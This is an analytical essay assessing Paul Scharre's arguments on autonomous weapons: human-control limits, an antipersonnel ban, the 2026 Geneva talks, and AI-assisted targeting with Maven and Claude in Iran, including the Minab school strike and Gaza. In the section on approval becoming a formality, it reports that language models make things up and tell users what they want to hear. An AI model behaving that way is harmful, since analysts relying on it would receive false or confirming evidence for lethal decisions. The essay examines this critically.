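Scharre's first rule sets a minimum of human involvement. Before anyone authorises an attack, a person must know enough about the intended target, the weapon, the surroundings and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. He adds that countries could agree to limit the area an autonomous weapon covers, how long it operates and which targets it may attack. He acknowledges that the rule would make autonomous weapons legitimate when armies follow it. Governments could adopt the rule as binding law or as a political declaration.

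Scharre's limits are meant to make "meaningful human control" more specific. Diplomats have tried to use that requirement to separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones, but the phrase has caused trouble for years, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate. Scharre's limits are more useful because an officer could check a planned attack against them. But they contain no numbers, so a government could set the limit at two and a half hours over hundreds of kilometres, which would allow the radar-hunting Harpy.

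Kokhanovskyy's drones would probably fail this test because they had no limit on targets, although their area was limited and their batteries presumably were too. The Russian drone would meet all three limits, since it was restricted to one gas station, one flight and one kind of object. It would fail the requirement that a person judge the attack lawful, but the existing laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilian sites, so Scharre's rule would have added little protection for the people in Zaporizhzhia. The same drone aimed at an army fuel depot would comply, which the rule is meant to allow.

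Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes a more basic objection, that once a drone has lost its link, the only human control left is what people put into it before launch, without having seen the particular target. He thinks prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. He wants a treaty that also makes the companies liable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants a treaty, but puts responsibility more firmly on the commander. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander "remains accountable" because nobody can hold a machine accountable.

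Scharre's requirement means a commander must have specific information before launch. A court could ask for that information, which would at least help a prosecutor here.

### A ban on weapons that target people

His second rule is a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. In 2018 he saw a case for such a ban but did not commit to it. By 2024 he listed it among the measures governments should pursue.

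His reasons are practical, and he had raised them before. An algorithm would struggle even more than people do to tell a combatant without a uniform from a farmer with a rifle protecting his land, or a real surrender from a feigned one. Mistakes about vehicles and equipment are less likely, so he thinks weapons that target people are riskier and that the harm they could do "far exceeds their military value".

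Scharre's claim about military value is the weakest part of his argument, at least in Ukraine. He writes in his article that both armies use small drones against personnel, and by 2026 drones were causing most of the casualties near the front. A drone that could find infantry by itself would be very useful to an army short of pilots. Scharre may still be right about the harm, but an army that is losing a war won't necessarily weigh it against military value as he does.

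Compliance with a ban would also be hard to check. Kramer explains that developers can train a drone to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person". The drone looks the same whichever category it targets. Ukraine's investigators could read the code in the Russian drones only because it was unencrypted. Trucks also have drivers, so a ban that permits attacks on vehicles would still let machines kill many people.

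Scharre wrote that states could ban these weapons "before their use becomes widespread", and there is still time to do that. Kokhanovskyy described one trial that his company has not repeated, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia was not aiming at people. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) judged in September that a battlefield dominated by such weapons had not arrived but was plausible within a few years. But it is probably too late to ban them before their first use. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, that chance passed within months of Scharre's article.

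Governments can still ban weapons that armies have already used, as they did with chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Scharre counts both bans as relative successes. He also argues that governments hesitate over autonomous weapons because the harm is still uncertain. Documented deaths would reduce that uncertainty, though evidence that the weapons work would also make them more attractive.

The other three measures he proposes are shared practices for testing military AI, an agreement to keep nuclear weapons under strict human control, and rules to prevent accidents between autonomous drones.

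### The dispute over a total ban

Scharre calls attempts to ban autonomous weapons entirely "well meaning" but "likely futile", because the weapons' military value is "simply too great". He adds that a ban without the major military powers would be meaningless. His own examples don't fit this claim well, since they include the treaty banning cluster munitions, which neither the United States nor Russia has joined.

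Scharre describes the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 organisations, as seeking a total ban on autonomous weapons before they are in use. The coalition's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) says that these weapons are already reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, and that states still have time to negotiate a legal instrument. The ICRC also wants a new treaty. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) calls the weapons "already a reality". As the title suggests, the ICRC mainly wants to stop the kinds it considers unacceptable.

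Scharre and some of these campaigners therefore disagree less than they did. In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president issued a joint appeal that, according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, did not call for a blanket ban. Their red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", is close to Scharre's second rule.

They still disagree about why. Scharre opposes antipersonnel weapons mostly because machines would make bad mistakes about people. If software became better than a frightened 20-year-old at recognising surrender, much of his case would no longer apply. Some experts told Kramer that armies should eventually have to put AI in their weapons, since an ordinary shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. Hinds rejects this reasoning. To her, letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better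 technology". Her argument holds up better than Scharre's if AI keeps improving, but it will persuade only people who already share her moral premise.

### The decision in Geneva

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons such as land mines and blinding lasers. CCW decisions require consensus, so any one country can block them. Scharre called this "a recipe for dysfunction". On a Carnegie Council podcast, six years after his first book, he said it was an open question whether countries would "come together at all".

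Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons barely reached a compromise at 4:30 in the morning on 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating a rulebook, and about 100 countries wanted binding rules. Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR. The compromise gives governments two years to develop rules but doesn't settle whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief called it a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

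Scharre was right that consensus would let a few large arms producers weaken what most countries wanted. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International, named Russia's opposition in particular. His doubt about whether countries could agree on anything now looks slightly too pessimistic, although so far they have agreed only to write a document.

The outcome in Geneva is also a problem for Scharre's alternative, a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons. He expects a total ban to fail because the great powers oppose it, but the United States and Russia resisted binding rules of any kind, which would include his narrower ban. Political declarations may not work either. In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel all declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for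 Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Scharre's ban would ask these governments to give up less than a total ban would, which may help its chances in the next two years. He also suggested the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, but a ban passed there over American and Russian objections would leave out two of the powers he considers essential.

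## Iran and Gaza: AI targeting tools and the speed of war

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers chose targets with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI targeting tool. Maven included Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) made by the company Anthropic. Tech Brew reported that Maven helped pick and rank around 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

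Maven doesn't fire anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon by Scharre's definition. It still matters to his argument because he expects officers to keep approving strikes while relying more and more on information they cannot properly check.

### What Maven and Claude did

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes the targeting process, drawing partly on a talk by the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Maven gathers radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications, and combines them into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can ask for a list of targets of a certain type, such as missile batteries, ranked by importance. When an officer selects a target, Maven suggests which unit should strike it, from which direction and with which weapon. After the strike, it processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes. Officers previously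 had to consult eight or nine separate systems to do all this.

People choose from the list and order the strike. Officers are also supposed to review every target before the order goes out.

Claude's role is less clear. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the military used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". According to a Washington Post report relayed by Responsible Statecraft, Maven and Claude together proposed hundreds of targets before the first attack, with coordinates and an order of priority. But according to a New York Times report, republished by the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. These accounts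 may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest with coordinates and a rank is close to a proposed target.

Hours before the strikes, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The military used Claude despite the order, because removing it from the Pentagon's systems would have taken months.

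Scharre discussed this in March interviews with Vox, CNN and Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast. When Vox asked him what Claude was doing in the war, for *How the US might be using AI in Iran* (4 March 2026), he said "We don't know yet" but offered some educated guesses, such as going through satellite images of targets and working out which to strike next. He said the military had used narrower AI to recognise objects in drone video for almost a decade, but large language models were new. He was more definite by June, when he wrote in *Losing the War of the Future* that the US military had used AI in Iran to prioritise targets and plan strikes, and that this was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield.

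Scharre told Vox that "no one's unleashing the swarm of killer robots today", but that things were heading that way. According to a summary of the Odd Lots podcast episode *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), nobody was seriously proposing to let current AI make life-or-death targeting decisions alone, and the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over who sets the rules.

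### When approval becomes a formality

Scharre told Vox that critics of Israel's war in Gaza thought human approval there may sometimes have been "more of a rubber stamp" because of the number of strikes and the amount of information to review. He did not apply this criticism to Iran. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, who feared that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output, a tendency known as automation bias.

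Scharre goes further in a short article of his own from the same day, CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). He argues that as people hand over more tasks to AI, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, they will no longer be able to supervise everything it does and "will be forced to trust" it. But language models make things up and tend to give users the answers they want. An analyst who already believes that a building is a headquarters might get only the evidence that supports that belief.

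Scharre wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster while keeping it under human control. Those aims conflict if people cannot supervise the software. He mostly recommends better testing before use, and the article proposes no specific rules, despite its title. He argues that armies need rules for their own benefit, because they want weapons that work as intended. After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the US military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. He says people were "in the loop" for both shootdowns, though the battery fired automatically in the second.

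The pace of the Iran campaign does not by itself show that approval was a formality. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many officers can work at once. If each target needed two hours of checking, 250 people on eight-hour shifts could check them all, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets well before the war. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* mentions a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour and suggests that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, had confirmed reaching it. But in the quoted remark, Cooper said only that work that once took hours or days now took seconds. Better evidence would be how often reviewers rejected a target and whether they had any information besides what was on the screen.

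### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). The Trump administration at first blamed Iran without giving evidence, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes. By mid-March, a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault.

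The best-supported explanation is an outdated target database. The school had once been part of a military base, and Klare reports that US intelligence maps still didn't show the change. But satellite images showed separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an American analyst flagged the change in 2019 but used a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

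If this is right, the mistake was already several years old when Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* similarly reports that, according to former military leaders, the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had built up over decades. People would have reviewed the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The officials cited in the New York Times report also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

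The software may still have played a part. Klare also reports, citing Central Command's preliminary assessment, that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although he calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew on the old database. The AI would then have passed on the error and perhaps made the data look more current than it was.

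Some lawyers put more weight on the pace of work. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may not have produced the faulty intelligence but quickly turned it into a decision, with fewer chances to verify it. This is plausible, since a reviewer with hundreds of targets will spend less time on each. But the school, unlike a mobile missile launcher, was a fixed site. It had stood there for about a decade, and if Semafor's sources are right, the reviewers had a day or two. More time would have helped only if they had used it to look at recent pictures or find the 2019 note.

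Staffing decisions at the Pentagon may also have mattered. Michigan Public reported that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut back a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. The office that oversees responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Nobody knows whether more staff would have caught the mistake at Minab, but it was the kind of error the civilian-protection office was meant to prevent.

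The military's own findings might settle some of this. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a first report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. Experts told the Washington Post that the school's location did not make it a legitimate target.

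Minab therefore supports only part of the worry about approval. People apparently reviewed the target and their review failed, but there is no good evidence that they deferred to a machine. They seem to have checked the target against the same old record it came from. A second reviewer adds little protection when both reviewers rely on the same wrong entry.

### Whether AI could spare civilians

Four days after the strike, Scharre told Vox that if the wrong target is on the list, armies will "hit the wrong thing very precisely", and that AI won't necessarily fix this. His warning has held up well. He thinks AI could also help armies hit military targets and avoid civilians, if they are trying to. He points to the Second World War, when air forces devastated whole cities because they could not reliably hit a single factory. Armies that don't care about civilians could use the same technology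 to commit atrocities faster.

The comparison is fair, but guided weapons account for most of the improvement since 1945, and they came long before Maven. The case for AI is stronger when the software is used for a narrow task. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said that software could probably be trained to distinguish a rifle from a rake in a dark alley better than people can. Detecting that a playground has been added to a military building is a similar task, and much easier than judging whether someone with a rifle is a combatant. Software that compared old target lists with new satellite images might well have flagged the school, though simply connecting the 2019 note to the database might have done so too.

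He also suggested in that interview that officers assessing a nuclear warning could ask an AI system to make the best case that the alarm is false, instead of asking it how likely an attack is. The same approach would suit target lists just as well. An AI system used only to argue that each proposed target was really a school or a clinic would at least challenge the reviewers' assumptions.

Such a tool would still make mistakes, especially against an enemy trying to fool it. Lawfare retells a story from Scharre about eight Marines who got past a system trained to detect Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree. Scharre is also wary of the promise that automation saves lives. He told 80,000 Hours that the inventor of the Gatling gun hoped faster firing would mean fewer soldiers on the battlefield, but that the gun's descendants killed enormous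 numbers of soldiers in the First World War.

### Gaza

Most of what outsiders know about AI targeting in Gaza comes from journalists. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israel was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for air strikes, with an error rate as high as 10 per cent, according to Machines Like Us' *Gaza is a Window into the Future of War* (2024). At that rate, a list of 1,000 people would wrongly include about 100, and reviewers who approved nearly everyone on it would catch few of those errors. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

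Scharre has said fairly little about this in print. A month after the +972 report, he appeared on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast. The published description of the episode, *War is a Laboratory for AI with Paul Scharre* (2024), mentions Gaza only in passing and lists the investigation as further reading. In the Vox interview, he described systems that reportedly combined location, phone and social media data to develop targets quickly, and he repeated the "rubber stamp" criticism without saying whether he agreed. His June essay has one sentence on Gaza, which again uses the word "reportedly". His evidence for the dangers of these tools comes mostly from elsewhere.

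### An arms race in speed

Scharre's larger worry is that when both sides have such tools, they could end up in an arms race in speed, as he told 80,000 Hours in December 2025. If one army cuts the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to minutes, the other starts losing equipment before its officers can respond. It then automates too, even if its software makes worse decisions than people would, and the first army has to go faster still. Scharre credits Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, with raising the problem. Work asked how the United States should respond to rivals whose machines made poor but fast decisions.

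Scharre fears a "flash war", in which two sides' systems react to each other and escalate before anyone understands why. He compares this to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to step in. Such trading has produced "flash crashes", or sudden collapses in price. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too violently, but armies have no equivalent. Scharre told the podcast that a speed limit on warfare was appealing but that he did not know how to make one work.

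This process could end in what some Chinese scholars call a battlefield singularity, the point at which combat moves too fast for people to control. Scharre imagines thousands of drones on each side and commanders who, like football coaches, can change the plan but not play the ball. He put this 30 or 40 years away, except in cyberspace, where he expects attackers and defenders to hand over control to machines much sooner. In physical combat, missiles still take time to fly, and even a rapid ground invasion would take days.

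The war in Iran showed that an army with AI can pick targets very quickly, but it is weak evidence of a race for speed, because Iran did not have to match that pace. In Scharre's own account, Iran hit back at bases with missiles and drones, which did not require faster decisions than the Americans were making. The trading analogy also fits many targets poorly, because an air force that is an hour late can usually still destroy a factory, whereas a trader who is a millisecond late loses the deal. The analogy fits missile defence much better, and perhaps the hunt for mobile launchers.

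Iran fits Scharre's timetable less well. In the December interview, he expected that AI would take perhaps 15 to 20 years to start synthesising and analysing intelligence reports before commanders saw them. Within three months, Maven was doing something close to that. His forecast looks much too slow for headquarters software, though not necessarily for swarms, which also need hardware and new ways of commanding it.

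He expected delay mainly because armies are slow to adopt technology, as he had warned in 2018. Even after they get the equipment, officers have to work out a new way of fighting with it. They also want to protect their identity as pilots or soldiers. Air Force drone crews wear flight suits and sit in something like a cockpit, although the aircraft is thousands of miles away. The Army cares less about pilots, but it sent its drone operators to Iraq and Afghanistan because, as Scharre puts it, "soldiers don't telecommute to war". In his June essay he says that this left roughly two-thirds of them at home between deployments, not flying.

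Maven faced fewer of these barriers. It gave officers one screen instead of eight or nine and didn't challenge anyone's idea of what a soldier is. That could explain why AI came into use for targeting so much faster than Scharre expected, and it suggests that adoption is less likely to be as fast where the software would replace a pilot.

### Losing the war of the future

The June *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* is about a different danger, that the United States will lose its technological lead. Scharre calls the war with Iran America's "first taste of a new era of warfare". Over 39 days the United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes. Iran launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, destroyed or damaged at least eight US aircraft and killed seven US service members. When he wrote, the Iranian government was still in place and still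 had a stranglehold on the Strait of Hormuz.

He argues that cheap drones and AI are narrowing the military gap between strong and weak. Iran's Shahed drone costs about $35,000, or $7,000 by some recent estimates, while a Patriot missile to shoot it down costs $4 million. He calls such a shootdown "only ever" a Pyrrhic victory, which overstates it, because the defender also saves whatever the drone would have hit, which could be a $300 million aircraft. The supply of missiles is a bigger problem. By his figures, the United States used about half of its Patriots in the war, and replacing its losses will take years. Cheaper interceptors would help with both cost and supply. One, the Merops, costs around $15,000, which is less than the higher estimate for a Shahed and about twice the lower one.

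The essay's most striking examples involve missiles more than cheap drones. Iranian missiles destroyed the $300 million E-3 early warning aircraft, and missiles struck the five refuelling planes Scharre mentions. CNAS's *New Age of Missiles, Drones Reshapes Battlefields Around the World* (2026), a notice of his July Bloomberg interview about the essay, emphasised the spread of ballistic missiles. Ukraine's drone boats, which crippled much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, are a better example of what he has in mind.

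The Iran war doesn't show AI helping the weaker side either, since the AI in Scharre's account of it was American. He writes that Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, and predicts that "every military and nonstate group on the planet" will soon have access to tools like those the United States used. He is probably right about the models, because companies release capable ones for anyone to download. But Maven also depended on satellites, radar, intercepted communications and aircraft ready to strike, which an armed group can't get by downloading a model. A language model might help such a group plan an attack or go through public satellite images. That would be a real gain for a group that had no analysts, but it is far less than choosing 1,000 targets in a day.

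Scharre thinks access to a technology matters less than how it is used. In the 1920s and 1930s all the leading powers had access to tanks and aircraft carriers, and the advantage went to those that worked out how to fight with them. He wants Washington to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, mend its relations with AI companies and buy far more cheap drones. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is acquiring 50,000.
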